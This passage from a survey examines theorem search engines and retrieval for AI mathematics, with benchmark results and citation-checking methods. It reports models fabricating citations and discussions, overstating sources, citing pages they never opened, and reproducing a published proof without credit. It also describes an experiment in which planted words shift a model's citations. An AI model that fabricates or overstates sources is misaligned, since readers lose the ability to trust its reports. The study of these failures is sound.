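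The team used two measures. Hit@$k$ is the share of queries for which the right theorem is among the first $k$ results. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, over all queries, of 1 divided by the rank of the right theorem, or 0 if it is missing. Suppose the right theorem ranks first, fourth and fifteenth for three queries and is missing from the top 20 for a fourth. Then Hit@1 is 25%, Hit@10 is 50% and Hit@20 is 75%. The MRR is (1 + 1/4 + 1/15 + 0)/4 ≈ 0.33.

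| System | Theorem Hit@1 | Theorem Hit@10 | Theorem Hit@20 | Theorem MRR | Paper Hit@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem search | 17.1% | 38.7% | 45.0% | 0.243 | 56.8% |
| Theorem search with reranker | 18.9% | 43.2% | 45.0% | 0.270 | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 17.1% | 25.2% | 27.0% | 0.196 | – |
| ChatGPT 5.2 with search | 11.7% | 18.0% | 19.8% | 0.139 | – |
| Google Search | – | – | – | – | 37.8% |
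| arXiv's own search | – | – | – | – | 2.7% |

The last column counts a result as correct if it comes from the right paper, which is the only measure that works for Google and arXiv's search.

Without the reranker, the engine put the right theorem first no more often than Gemini did, but it did better further down the list. That may be enough for RAG, since a model can easily read 20 statements and choose one, but it helps less if the program passes on only the first result. The reranker raised Hit@10 by five queries but Hit@1 by only two, from 19 to 21, which is weak evidence that it helps put the right theorem first.

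The team counted a correct theorem with the wrong number as a miss, so the chatbots' scores partly reflect citation errors rather than failed searches. The chatbots also tended to list several theorems from the same paper. Gemini's lists covered 11 different papers on average, compared with 17 for the engine. Both chatbots date from late 2025, and newer models that search repeatedly may do better.

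### Do slogans and context help?

In the one direct comparison, searching slogans worked much better than searching the original LaTeX. With a small embedding model, Gemma 0.3B, theorem-level Hit@20 was 25.2% for slogans and 9.0% for LaTeX. The team did not report this comparison for the engine's much larger model, which might handle symbols better.

They tested other choices on a smaller collection of 7,356 statements, mainly in algebraic geometry. Scores on this collection are much higher because it has far fewer wrong theorems that could be retrieved instead of the right one, so they are not comparable with the 45.0% above.

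| What DeepSeek saw when writing the slogan | Hit@1 | Hit@10 | Hit@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem only | 34.2% | 65.8% | 73.7% |
| Theorem and abstract | 31.6% | 64.5% | 73.7% |
| Theorem and first section | 36.8% | 73.7% | 76.3% |

The first section of a paper often explains its notation and main ideas, which may be why it helped more than the abstract did. But these percentages are consistent with a set of only 76 queries, in which case the gain is two queries in Hit@20 and six in Hit@10.

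The choice of slogan-writing model mattered more. When the models were given the theorem and abstract, Hit@20 was 84.2% with slogans by Claude Opus 4.5 and 73.7% with slogans by DeepSeek. Telling the embedding model that the search was for mathematics raised Hit@20 from 61.8% to 73.7%.

### What the search still misses

The engine failed to put the right theorem in its top 20 for 61 of the 111 queries, although all of those theorems were in its collection. The 45.0% success rate has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The true margin is probably wider, because the queries concern only 65 papers by a small number of authors and are not fully independent. Algebraic geometry is the main subject of 47 of those papers, so the score may not carry over to other fields. The people who wrote the queries also already knew the theorems, and someone who only suspects that a lemma exists would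 probably describe it less precisely.

A slogan can leave out a name or a hypothesis. Kurgan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the conversion to slogans "lossy" in *TheoremGraph*, a later project by the same group with 11.7 million statements. For formal mathematics, they add names back to the index. A slogan is therefore useful for finding a theorem, but a model should work from the original statement.

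Different fields can also state the same result in different language. For example, set theory defines the identity map by what it does to each element, while category theory defines it by how it combines with other maps. *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?* (Ye, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested embedding models on 270 pairs of equivalent statements, worded to look as different as possible. The model used in the theorem search engine ranked the matching statement first only 17.0% of the time, and in the top ten 63.0% of the time. It tended to group statements by field instead. After further training on theorems written both in English and in Lean, it ranked the match first 27.2% of the time. The exact figures depend on the setup, since *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) repeated the test with two of the other models and got higher scores for both. But mathematicians can't yet count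 on embeddings to find an answer that already exists in another field.

The engine also can't find results outside its collection. arXiv began in 1991, and many older papers exist only as scans. When someone asked in February 2026 about sources that need text recognition, Ilin (2026) replied in *Theorem Search* that the team planned to add them later, but not in the next couple of months.

*Matlas*, a second search engine, covers some of this gap. Ju and colleagues used text recognition on journal papers from 1826 to 2025 and on 1,900 textbooks, and extracted 8.07 million statements. They also tried to make each statement understandable on its own. A language model identifies the earlier definitions and results that a statement depends on, then rewrites the statement to include what it needs from them. The model starts with statements that depend on no others, so each later rewrite can use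 the earlier ones. This could preserve hypotheses that a slogan would drop, but an error in an early definition could spread to every statement that uses it. The team has not published any retrieval scores, so we can't yet tell which engine finds more.

*Matlas* covers 180 journals, chosen partly because the proceedings of mathematics' largest congress cite them often, so a lemma in an obscure journal may be missing. Both engines also look mainly for formally labelled statements, so they would probably miss the offhand remark from 1981 that answered Erdős problem 1089, unless it was labelled as a result.

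## Whether retrieval makes answers more accurate

A model can still answer incorrectly after a search finds the right theorem, because it may misinterpret the theorem or fail to use it. The model might also have answered correctly without the search. To measure how retrieval affects accuracy, researchers have to compare a model's answers with and without retrieval.

### A question about elliptic surfaces

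Alexander and colleagues put one question from algebraic geometry to Claude Opus 4.5 twice, first without their theorem search engine and then with it.

An elliptic surface is a family of curves, called fibres, arranged over another curve, called the base. Most of the fibres are elliptic curves, which look like the surface of a doughnut when drawn over the complex numbers. Each point of the surface lies on exactly one fibre, and a map called the fibration sends it to the point on the base that corresponds to that fibre. The surfaces in the question also have a section, a curve that crosses every fibre once and is therefore a copy of the base.

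Geometers study all such surfaces together by treating each one as a point in a space. This space is missing some of its limits, just as the set of numbers between 0 and 1 is missing its endpoints, and a standard construction adds them. The question was whether any of the added surfaces lacks the fibration that the original surfaces have.

A cylinder shows how that could happen. Its fibres are the vertical lines, and its bottom rim is a section because it touches each line once. If the rim shrinks to a point, the cylinder becomes a cone, with all the lines passing through its tip. The tip now belongs to every line, so the map that sent each point to its own line no longer works. The same thing happens to some elliptic surfaces in the limit. Their section shrinks to a point that all the fibres then pass through, and geometers call the result a pseudoelliptic surface.

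Without the engine, Claude answered that the fibration always survives. It reasoned in part that the section crosses each fibre once and that this number can't change in the limit, so the fibres must stay apart. Claude wrongly assumed that the section is still a curve in the limit. Once the section has shrunk to a point, there is no curve whose crossings can be counted. Claude also claimed that a piece of the limiting surface lying over a single point of the base would have to disappear, but pseudoelliptic pieces lie over a single point and remain.

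With the engine, Claude answered correctly that the fibration can be lost. It cited five numbered results from four papers, including one that states exactly when the section shrinks.

This is an illustration rather than a measurement, because the team chose the question and reported only one answer for each condition, and guessing would get a yes-or-no question right half the time. One of the four papers is by Giovanni Inchiostro, a member of the team, so the team presumably knew beforehand that the engine could supply what Claude needed. Ordinary web search might have found the same papers, but the team did not try it.

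### Recovering a removed citation

In a larger comparison, Kurgan and colleagues took 149 passages from mathematics papers released after February 2026, each citing a particular theorem or lemma in another paper. They deleted each citation and its bibliography entry, then asked models which result had been cited. The models were unlikely to have seen such recent papers in training.

Each model worked under three conditions. It could search the web freely, search the team's collection of theorem statements with ten results shown at a time, or browse a graph linking each statement to the ones it depends on. The table gives the share of passages for which the model named both the right paper and theorem, with the share for the right paper alone in brackets.

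| Model | Web search | Theorem search | Dependency graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.0% (75.2%) | 18.1% (40.9%) | 28.9% (59.7%) |
| ChatGPT 5.4 | 33.6% (52.3%) | 22.8% (40.9%) | 25.5% (45.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.1% (44.3%) | 12.1% (39.6%) | 14.8% (32.2%) |

Web search did best for every model. In the team's earlier test, theorem search found more of the right theorems than chatbots with web access did, but mathematicians had described those theorems from memory, so there was no text to look up. Here a model could search for a sentence from the passage, find the paper it came from and read the missing citation there. Kurgan and colleagues point out this shortcut but don't report how often models took it. They also set no common limit on the number of searches, and they accepted only the original paper's citation, even if another paper would have supported the passage equally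 well.

With the graph, Gemini found exact matches for 43 passages, up from 27 with plain theorem search. The other two models each gained only four exact matches, and Claude found the right paper less often with the graph.

Every condition used some form of search, so the test shows which kind worked best but doesn't measure how much search helps. A smaller experiment by the same team included a condition without retrieval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read plain English descriptions of 24 theorems and tried to state each one in Lean. All 24 were new additions to Lean's mathematical library, and the retrieved statements came from the previous version, so the model could not just look up the answers.

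Claude stated 5 of the 24 theorems correctly without retrieval and 8 with it. It stated 6 correctly with a keyword search of the library's contents, and 8 with both tools. The three extra theorems could easily be luck. The top 15 retrieved results also included only about 16% of the relevant statements. Claude got about ten theorems wrong in every condition, perhaps because some of the descriptions were too vague to identify a single statement.

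### Giving a model a similar problem

A retrieved text can also help by showing a method instead of supplying a fact. Wen, Zainal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MathNet* on 35 competition problems, each paired by experts with another problem that can be solved with a similar idea. In one pair, the Chinese problem is to prove that a product of 2,014 consecutive whole numbers, all greater than 1, can never equal a product of 4,028 such numbers. The Russian problem is to prove that multiplying a billion consecutive numbers never gives the same result as multiplying two million consecutive numbers.

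Seven models tried the 35 problems with no example, with an example chosen by embedding search, and with the experts' example. Each example came with its official solution. Human graders gave these scores:

| Model | No example | Chosen by embedding | Chosen by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 84.8% | 89.5% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.1% | 92.9% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 75.2% | 86.6% |
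| Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.4% | 83.8% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 55.5% | 52.4% |
| Olmo 3 Think | 45.2% | 54.6% | 47.6% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 15.1% | 14.3% | 16.7% |

Wen and colleagues conclude that examples help most when they share the structure of the problem, and that embedding search sometimes returns near misses that only add noise. The results for GPT-5 and DeepSeek fit this conclusion. But four of the seven models did better with examples chosen by embedding search than with those chosen by experts, and the averages across all seven are almost the same, at 66.5% and 67.3%, compared with 61.9% for no example.

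The results also depend on who did the grading. When language models graded the answers, the average scores were 62.2% with no example, 60.5% with an example selected by embedding and 65.4% with one chosen by experts. The examples selected by embedding now lowered the scores of five models, and GPT-5's gain from the experts' examples disappeared (87.1% without them, 85.8% with them). One problem out of 35 is worth almost 3 percentage points, and the standard errors on GPT-5's scores are about 6 to 7 points. The results are therefore weak evidence that a well-chosen example helps, and even weaker evidence that a badly chosen one hurts.

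Retrieval has a much clearer effect when the retrieved passage contains the answer, as with the general knowledge questions Kandpal and colleagues used. Solving a competition problem requires an idea, and a model that reads a related solution still has to work out how to apply that solution's idea to the new problem.

### When the search finds nothing useful

Searching by meaning works badly when the result a model needs is on a different topic from its question. A theorem about one kind of surface may depend on a lemma from linear algebra that shares no words with it. Kurgan and colleagues gave models a theorem and asked them to find the earlier results that its proof relied on, using six searches that each returned ten statements. GPT-5.5 found 26.4% of those earlier results, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 17.0%. Qwen3-8B, a small model, found about 4% before training on the task and 7.9% after.

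The trained model's queries were sensible and precise about the topic, but they rarely described the exact theorem that the proof used, because doing so takes the knowledge of the literature that the search was supposed to replace. Adding results one citation away from those it had found raised the small model's score to 13.4%, but nearly doubled the number of statements to sift through. Showing the model the results of its earlier searches made it do worse in the final test, because it tended to comment on them instead of writing a sharper query.

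A model that has only partly relevant passages should indicate this, or work out the rest and make clear that it did. Models do not always do so. On Hairer's First Proof question, for example, GPT-5.2 Pro cited a short sketch as a detailed proof. Insufficient context can be worse for the reader than no context, because an answer that cites a real source on the right topic looks well supported.

### Near misses

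Statements with high similarity scores in a theorem index are often different results. Kurgan and colleagues paired each statement in a large collection of Lean libraries with the most similar statement in the research literature. About 100,000 of these pairs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, and GPT-5.4 classified 52% of them as non-matches. The share was still 4% among pairs with a similarity above 0.95.

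Models can also mistake a similar result for the right one. A mathematician checked ten pairs that Claude Opus 4.8 had accepted as matches. Of the nine that Claude had called exact, the mathematician judged four exact and two inexact, and rejected three.

One of the inexact pairs concerned covering numbers. The covering number of a set is the smallest number of balls of a given radius needed to cover it. Some definitions require the centre of every ball to lie in the set, and others do not. For example, if the set contains only the numbers 0 and 2 and the radius is 1, a single ball centred at 1 covers both numbers, but 1 is not in the set, so the covering number is two under the stricter definition. The paper used the looser definition and the Lean library used the stricter one, under the same name. A model that retrieves a theorem about one and applies it to the other could get a wrong number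 even if the theorem is correct.

### Wrong sources, and conflicts with memory

Another of the ten pairs shows what can happen when the source itself is wrong. The Hadamard three-lines theorem limits the size of certain functions on a strip of the complex plane. If a function's size is at most $A$ on the left edge and at most $B$ on the right edge, then at a fraction $x$ of the way across it is at most

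$$A^{1-x} B^{x}.$$

With $A = 1$ and $B = 100$, the limit three-quarters of the way across is $100^{0.75} \approx 32$. One paper in the collection has the theorem's exponents swapped, which would make the limit $100^{0.25} \approx 3.2$. That is false, because the function $100^z$ has size 1 on the left edge and 100 on the right, but about 32 at that point.

The mathematician noticed the error and rejected the pair. Claude Opus 4.8 had called it an exact match and GPT-5.4 an inexact one, although both models were given the correct Lean version to compare against. A model answering a question might have only the misprinted version.

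In this case a model would do better to rely on its memory, since the three-lines theorem is well known and many textbooks state it correctly. But for the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a model trained before July 2026 has to rely on a source that contradicts what it learned. Always preferring the source, or always preferring memory, would therefore fail in one of these cases. For a specialised result the source is usually more reliable, because models recall such results so poorly, but there are also few other copies of the result that could expose a misprint.

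An otherwise accurate summary can also contain details that are not in the source. *ReportBench* (2025), a test of research assistants that write long reports, gives an example from OpenAI's Deep Research. The assistant found a paper on training models to write database queries and described its reward scheme correctly, but it credited the work to "Kulkarni and others", although the paper has no author by that name.

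### What search changed in Aletheia

Feng and colleagues say that their model often invented citations when it had no access to the web. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), a guide for researchers, warns that Gemini 2.5 Pro with search turned off often gives a plausible but wrong answer when asked where a theorem appears.

Web access alone did not solve this for the DeepMind model, which also needed extensive training in searching and browsing. Feng and colleagues do not quantify the improvement. They also gave the model Python, which helped only a little, probably because Gemini already made few calculation errors.

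The citation errors that remained were harder to spot. The "classical result" that the model wrongly credited to Galambos says that, in almost every whole number, each prime factor beyond a certain position is larger than the product of all the smaller ones. (This is true of the largest prime factor of 42 = 2 × 3 × 7, since 7 is more than 2 × 3 = 6, but not of 30 = 2 × 3 × 5, since 5 is less than 6.) The title of the real paper, "The sequences of prime divisors of integers", fits the claim, so a reader who only checked that the paper exists would have no reason to doubt the citation. Stronger models still make this kind of error. *QED* (2026), a paper on a proof-writing system, reports that a high percentage of citations by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were faulty in some way when no separate program checked them.

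Feng and colleagues' trial on the Erdős problems is better evidence of whether search improved the answers. Aletheia answered 13 problems as Erdős had intended, five by finding a published solution and eight by working out at least part of the solution itself. The team then gave all 13 to Gemini Deep Think, which used the same underlying model and about twice as much computing power, but didn't organise the work the way Aletheia does.

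| How Aletheia answered | Problems | Also solved by Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Found a published solution | 5 | 1 |
| Worked out a solution | 8 | 7 |

Deep Think was therefore nearly as good as Aletheia at the problems that needed a new argument, but fell behind on those somebody had already solved. This suggests that much of Aletheia's advantage came from search. But Aletheia had already solved all 13 problems in the comparison, so Deep Think could at best equal it, and Feng and colleagues do not specify whether Deep Think could also search.

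Aletheia's search also missed the published solutions to four of the eight problems it had solved itself. One of these, number 397, was almost identical to a question in a 2012 selection exam for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team. So nine of the 13 problems had published solutions, and Aletheia found five of the nine. The true rate is probably lower, because Aletheia may also have missed published solutions to other problems on the list that it didn't solve.

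### Old solutions to open Erdős problems

In 2025, GPT-5 found published solutions to ten Erdős problems. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* describes how Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke gave the model a link to a problem's web page, or a screenshot of it, and told it to search for a solution even though the page said the problem was open.

The first success was problem 339, which concerns the numbers one can make by adding members of a given set. It comes from a 100-page paper that lists many other problems and has been cited about 700 times. Someone looking for a solution would have had to guess which of the citing papers dealt with this problem. GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first attempt.

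Other solutions were hard to find because they were not written as solutions. Problem 1043 concerns a polynomial $f$ whose leading coefficient is 1, and the region of the complex plane where $|f(z)| \leq 1$. The question is whether there is always a line on which the region's shadow has length at most 2. For $f(z) = z$, the region is a disc of radius 1, and every shadow has length 2. Christian Pommerenke showed in 1961 that such a line does not always exist, by describing a region whose shadow on every line is longer than 2.386. But he wrote this in a brief remark between two theorems, and most of the proof was in an earlier paper in German. Even the published review of the 1961 paper did not mention the result. GPT-5 found the remark, then translated and explained the German proof so that Sawhney and Sellke could check it.

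The solution to problem 515 was in a 1984 paper that mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. The problem is about entire functions, which are smooth functions on the whole complex plane, while the paper proves a more general result about subharmonic functions. That result applies because the logarithm of an entire function's size is subharmonic. A keyword search based on the problem would probably have missed the paper.

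Sometimes GPT-5 also had to add a step. Part of problem 750 asks for graphs with certain properties in which every group of $m$ points contains almost $m/2$ points with no links between them. The paper that GPT-5 found shows instead that almost all of the $m$ points can always be split into two sets with no links inside either set. The larger set has at least half of those points, which is what the problem asks for. GPT-5 made this deduction without being prompted. The deduction is easy, but a search engine would at best have returned the paper and left the reader to work out why it was relevant.

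Sawhney and Sellke never saw GPT-5 present a wrong reference as a solution, though it sometimes overstated partial results. They do not report how many problems the search found nothing for, so a success rate cannot be calculated from the ten successes. Other mathematicians, including Thomas Bloom and Terence Tao, have since posted failed searches on the Erdős problems site. Sawhney and Sellke call such failures a "soft certificate" that no solution is in print. Aletheia failed to find four solutions that people later found, which suggests that a failed search is very weak evidence.

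A model with access to search may also fail to use it when it should. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 for the smallest number of checks, as a function of a size $n$, that a certain type of error-correcting code needs. GPT-5 first insisted that the answer was about $n$, and it invented a discussion on a question-and-answer site in which one of them had asked this and received that answer. When they challenged it, GPT-5 produced a short, correct proof that the code needs at least about $n/2$ checks, and they then found a construction showing that this is enough.

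The researchers soon learned that Noga Alon had published the same result almost three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as his. GPT-5 had apparently reproduced the proof from its training without identifying its source. When the researchers asked GPT-5 Pro in a new query whether it knew anything about the question, it returned Alon's paper and the theorem number. But they only thought to ask after they knew that the paper existed.

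## Checking that a source supports the answer and that its theorem applies

A citation in a proof can fail because the source doesn't exist, because it doesn't contain the claimed result, or because the result doesn't justify the step. Suppose a proof cites the extreme value theorem from a calculus textbook to show that the function $f(x) = x$ has a largest value on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1. The textbook exists, and it does state that every continuous function on a nonempty compact set reaches a maximum there. But a compact set of numbers must include its limit points, and this set leaves out 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't apply. The claim is also false, because for any number in the set there is a larger one that is still below 1.

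A library catalogue can show whether a cited textbook exists, but not whether it supports the answer. *Re²Math* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses "grounding" to mean that a source supports the stated result, and "sufficiency" to mean that the result, with its hypotheses met, justifies the proof step. A reader can check grounding from the source alone, but needs the proof as well to check sufficiency.

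### Checking an answer claim by claim

Programs that check grounding usually split an answer into small claims and compare each one with the passage it cites. *Dr.Credit* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a language model to break a claim into its factual parts, keep every number, date and condition, and test each part against the supplied sources alone. For example, one source about the launch and another about the money can together support the claim "A launched in 2024 and raised $10 million", but neither is enough by itself.

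Citation recall and citation precision summarise the results for a whole answer. Recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) defines precision as the share of citations that support their statements. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) counts a citation towards precision even if it supports only part of a statement, provided that the statement's citations together support all of it.

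Suppose an answer makes four statements. The first has one citation, which fully supports it. The second has two citations, each supporting half of it. The third has one irrelevant citation, and the fourth has none. Two of the four statements are fully supported, so recall is 50%. Three of the four citations help support their statements, so precision is 75%. A system could raise its recall by citing every page on the internet for every statement, but its precision would be close to zero.

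An answer can score 100% on both measures and still be wrong. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes how a paragraph can combine true, well-cited facts about two people with the same name into an account of somebody who does not exist. In mathematics, an answer could similarly combine results from two papers that define a term differently, such as "covering number".

Yes-or-no checks also tend to miss overstatement. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) describes a report that concluded that generating images from discrete tokens looked more promising than building on Stable Diffusion. One of the papers the report cited found that people preferred images from Emu3, a token-based model, to images from SDXL, a diffusion model. But a table in the same paper showed Emu3 scoring lower than SDXL on a different test.

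To measure this, the team had one program collect evidence for each of a report's main conclusions and another collect evidence against it, both from the report's own sources. A model then scored each conclusion for overstatement, from 1 (none) to 5. On one of the four sets of questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Part of the reason may be that models cite sources they haven't read, since a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, opened only 19% of the pages it cited. ChatGPT overstated a mathematical source in the June First Proof test, when it cited a theorem as true for every starting point although the source proves it for almost every one.

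Even a perfect grounding check would not catch an error in the source, such as the misprinted three-lines theorem. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, to the cited passage, and to the reliability of the source.

### Citations added after the answer

A citation can be correct without showing where the answer came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It writes that answer, then searches the retrieved documents for one that supports it and cites that document. The citation is correct, but the model would have given the same answer without the document. Some systems always write the whole answer first and search for supporting sources afterwards.

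In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested how easily a model can be made to cite a different passage. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answer questions from five passages and cite one passage for each sentence. Then they copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary.

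The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of sentences on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did about as badly. The planted words repeat part of the claim, so the model may sometimes have treated them as weak evidence instead of just matching words.

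Wallat and colleagues had reported a much higher figure, 57%, for a similar test of a larger model, Command R+. But they counted only cases in which the second answer repeated the copied phrase, and they chose the phrases differently, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

A model that picks sources by matching words is more likely to cite a similar theorem with different hypotheses. If the source does prove the lemma, a mathematician who only needs the lemma to be true may not mind how the model chose the citation.

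### Finding a theorem that completes a proof

Lyu and colleagues built a benchmark in May 2026 that tests grounding and sufficiency together. They started from published papers whose LaTeX source is on arXiv and used a language model to find places where the proof of the main theorem relies on a result cited from another work. Then they cut the proof off just before the citation. A system receives the paper's setup, the theorem to be proved and up to five blocks (sentences, equations or similar units) of the proof immediately before the cut. It has to find a published theorem that justifies the next step.

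The collection has 860 gaps from 631 papers. The test uses 200 of them, 40 from each of five areas of mathematics. For each gap, the model writes one query for Google Scholar, sees details of the top 20 results and may open one. The search leaves out anything published after the year of the original paper. The model then returns a source and a theorem.

A separate model checks the answer for grounding and sufficiency. An answer is grounded if the returned statement appears in the source or faithfully restates a theorem there. The model does not check that the theorem is true. An answer is sufficient if the theorem, combined with what the proof has already established, justifies the step. A stronger theorem counts if the proof meets any extra hypotheses. The source need not be the one cited in the original paper, because the same theorem often appears in several papers and books.

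| Model | Described the needed result | Grounded | Grounded and sufficient | Sufficient when given the authors' source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.0% | 24.0% | 7.0% | 12.7% |
| Grok 4 | 26.5% | 41.5% | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.5% | 24.0% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.5% | 25.0% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.0% | 29.0% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.0% | 12.0% | 2.0% | 7.5% |
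| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 40.5% | 17.0% | 1.0% | 2.7% |

Grok 4 returned a properly sourced theorem for 83 of the 200 gaps, but only seven of those theorems justified the step. The first column shows how often each model, before searching, correctly described the kind of result it needed. This did not predict success. Kimi K2 Thinking described the needed result correctly almost eight times as often as GPT-5.2 but filled only one more gap.

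Many of the failures were real theorems on the right topic. One proof needed a lower bound, proportional to $n^{k+1}$, on the number of cliques in a network of $n$ points. A clique here is a group of $k + 1$ points that are all linked to one another. GPT-5.2 returned a theorem with hypotheses similar to those of the missing theorem, but it guarantees only a structure whose parts have about $\log n$ points each. In a network of a million points, ignoring constants, the proof would need about $10^{18}$ triangles ($k = 2$), while a structure of that size would supply only a few thousand.

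In another case, the proof needed to show that a certain heat equation cannot be brought to rest by acting on only part of the space. Three models returned such results from a relevant paper, but for a different equation, space or time limit. DeepSeek V3.2 opened the same paper and found the theorem that applied.

### How much the low scores show

Allowing only one query and one opened source makes the task much harder than ordinary research. In Kurgan and colleagues' test, where models could search the web freely, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the exact theorem behind 57.0% of the removed citations, but it scored 2.0% here. The contrast suggests that the search rules account for much of the low scores, although the tasks also differ, since a model in that test could find the original paper online and read the missing citation.

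Even when models received the cited source and didn't have to search for it, the best score was only 12.7%, or 9 of 71. Lyu and colleagues could obtain the cited source for only 74 of the 200 gaps, and a few of those failed to load in some runs. The standard prompt also shortens long papers to a fixed length. If the same limit applied here, some models may not have received the page with the theorem.

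The scores are too close to rank most of the models. Claude's 14 successes are compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 11%, and the ranges for all the other models except Qwen3-235B Thinking overlap with that range. One person reviewed 175 of the judge's decisions and overturned three of the 45 successes. Those reversals would lower Claude's score to 6.5% and GPT-5.2's to 2.0%.

The judge may have been too generous in other cases. The rules exclude the paper that the gap came from, unless it states or proves the needed theorem independently of the passage with the citation. But five models succeeded in a case about Brownian motion with a source that has the same title as the original paper, and Claude did the same in a case about symplectic geometry. In these six successes, the models may have just found the original paper and read the theorem there.

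Newer models have replaced all seven and would probably score higher. But in October, First Proof's referees still found the citations inadequate in most of GPT-6 Astra's solutions.

### A gap about Steinberg groups

One of the gaps shows how a search can fail even when a model understands what it needs. The paper concerns matrices and a basic operation on them, adding a multiple of one row to another. Some relations between these operations are obvious. For example, adding a row twice and then three more times is the same as adding it five times. The Steinberg group consists of formal sequences of such operations, and treats two sequences as equal only if standard relations like this one make them equal. A sequence may therefore count as nontrivial in the Steinberg group even though carrying it out leaves every matrix unchanged. These sequences form a group called $K_2$:

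$$K_2^G(R) = \ker\big(\mathrm{St}(\Phi, R) \to G(R)\big).$$

$R$ is the ring, or number system, that the matrix entries come from, $G(R)$ is the group of actual matrices, and $\Phi$ specifies the type of matrix. The kernel, written "ker", is the set of sequences that the map sends to the identity matrix. The paper's goal is to prove that $K_2$ stays the same when the entries may also be polynomials in a variable $t$, that is, $K_2^G(R[t]) \cong K_2^G(R)$.

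At the gap, the proof needs a "gluing" property, which roughly means that facts about the Steinberg group over simpler rings can be combined into one over $R[t]$. The proof cites Tulenbaev's 1983 paper "The Steinberg group of a polynomial ring". According to the benchmark's reference answer, the property holds if $R$ is a regular ring (a technical smoothness condition) that contains a given field, and the type is $A_\ell$ with $\ell \geq 4$. Type $A_\ell$ means matrices with $\ell + 1$ rows, so the result covers matrices with at least five rows.

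A model could answer correctly from another source, but it would have to check that the theorem covers the ring and matrix size in question. A theorem for $\ell \geq 3$ under the same assumptions would be enough, since it includes every case with $\ell \geq 4$. A theorem for $\ell \geq 5$ would leave out $\ell = 4$, the case of matrices with five rows, and a theorem that required $R$ itself to be a field would not cover the other regular rings.

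None of the seven models returned a source. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 had correctly described the needed result, and six of the seven queries included Tulenbaev's name, but the 1983 paper never appeared among the top 20 results. An index of individual theorems would help only if it included this paper, and arXiv began eight years after the paper was published.

The models were right to return nothing if they had found nothing suitable, but the benchmark scores this the same as returning a wrong theorem. It therefore rewards guessing, like the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

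### Checking citations while writing a proof

*QED*, the proof-writing system from April 2026, has a separate program that makes five checks on every citation:

1. The web address works.
2. The title and authors match.
3. The source has the stated theorem at the stated place.
4. The quotation matches the source word for word.
5. The proof meets all of the theorem's conditions.

The first two checks test whether the source exists, the next two test grounding, and the last tests sufficiency. To allow these checks, the model writing the proof must quote each theorem exactly, give its location and show that its conditions hold. It must also list those conditions among the smaller goals the proof sets out to prove. If a proof fails these checks, the system does not examine the rest of its reasoning line by line.

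The developers tested the model on two probability problems without some of these requirements. Without the required format, the model misstated a cited theorem in some attempts, which made its use of the theorem invalid. Without the separate check, one attempt relied on a theorem that appeared only in unpublished notes. The developers did not measure how often such errors happened.

With GPT-5.5 doing the checking, the system accepted 17 of 214 attempted proofs, and experts agreed that all 17 were correct. Because the system accepted so few, the true rate of wrong acceptances could still be as high as about 16%. The result also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

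Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, applied similar rules to every step of a proof. For each step, a model writes a more detailed version and lists what the step depends on, sorted into earlier facts in the proof, outside results, and routine background such as basic algebra. The model records every outside result in a "theorem ledger" with its exact wording, a proof or precise source, and the reason it applies. A step stays open until all of this is complete, and the model accepts the proof only when no step is open. To reject a step as flawed, the model must identify a specific false statement or invalid inference.

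Take the usual proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. One step moves from "$a^2$ is even" to "$a$ is even". The proof itself supplies the facts that $a^2$ is even and that $a$ is a whole number. The outside result is that a whole number must be even if its square is even. The step is valid only if that result is true and $a$ really is a whole number. (The square root of 2 has an even square but is not a whole number, so the result does not apply to it.)

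Writing out the outside result helped expose an error in one of Aletheia's proofs, an answer to Weinberger's First Proof question. The proof used the Euler characteristic, which for a finite surface is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. For a cube this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. If one finite surface covers another in two complete layers, it has twice as many corners, edges and faces, so its Euler characteristic is twice as large. The proof applied this doubling rule to infinite spaces, using a version of the Euler characteristic that does not depend on counting, and the rule can fail in that setting.

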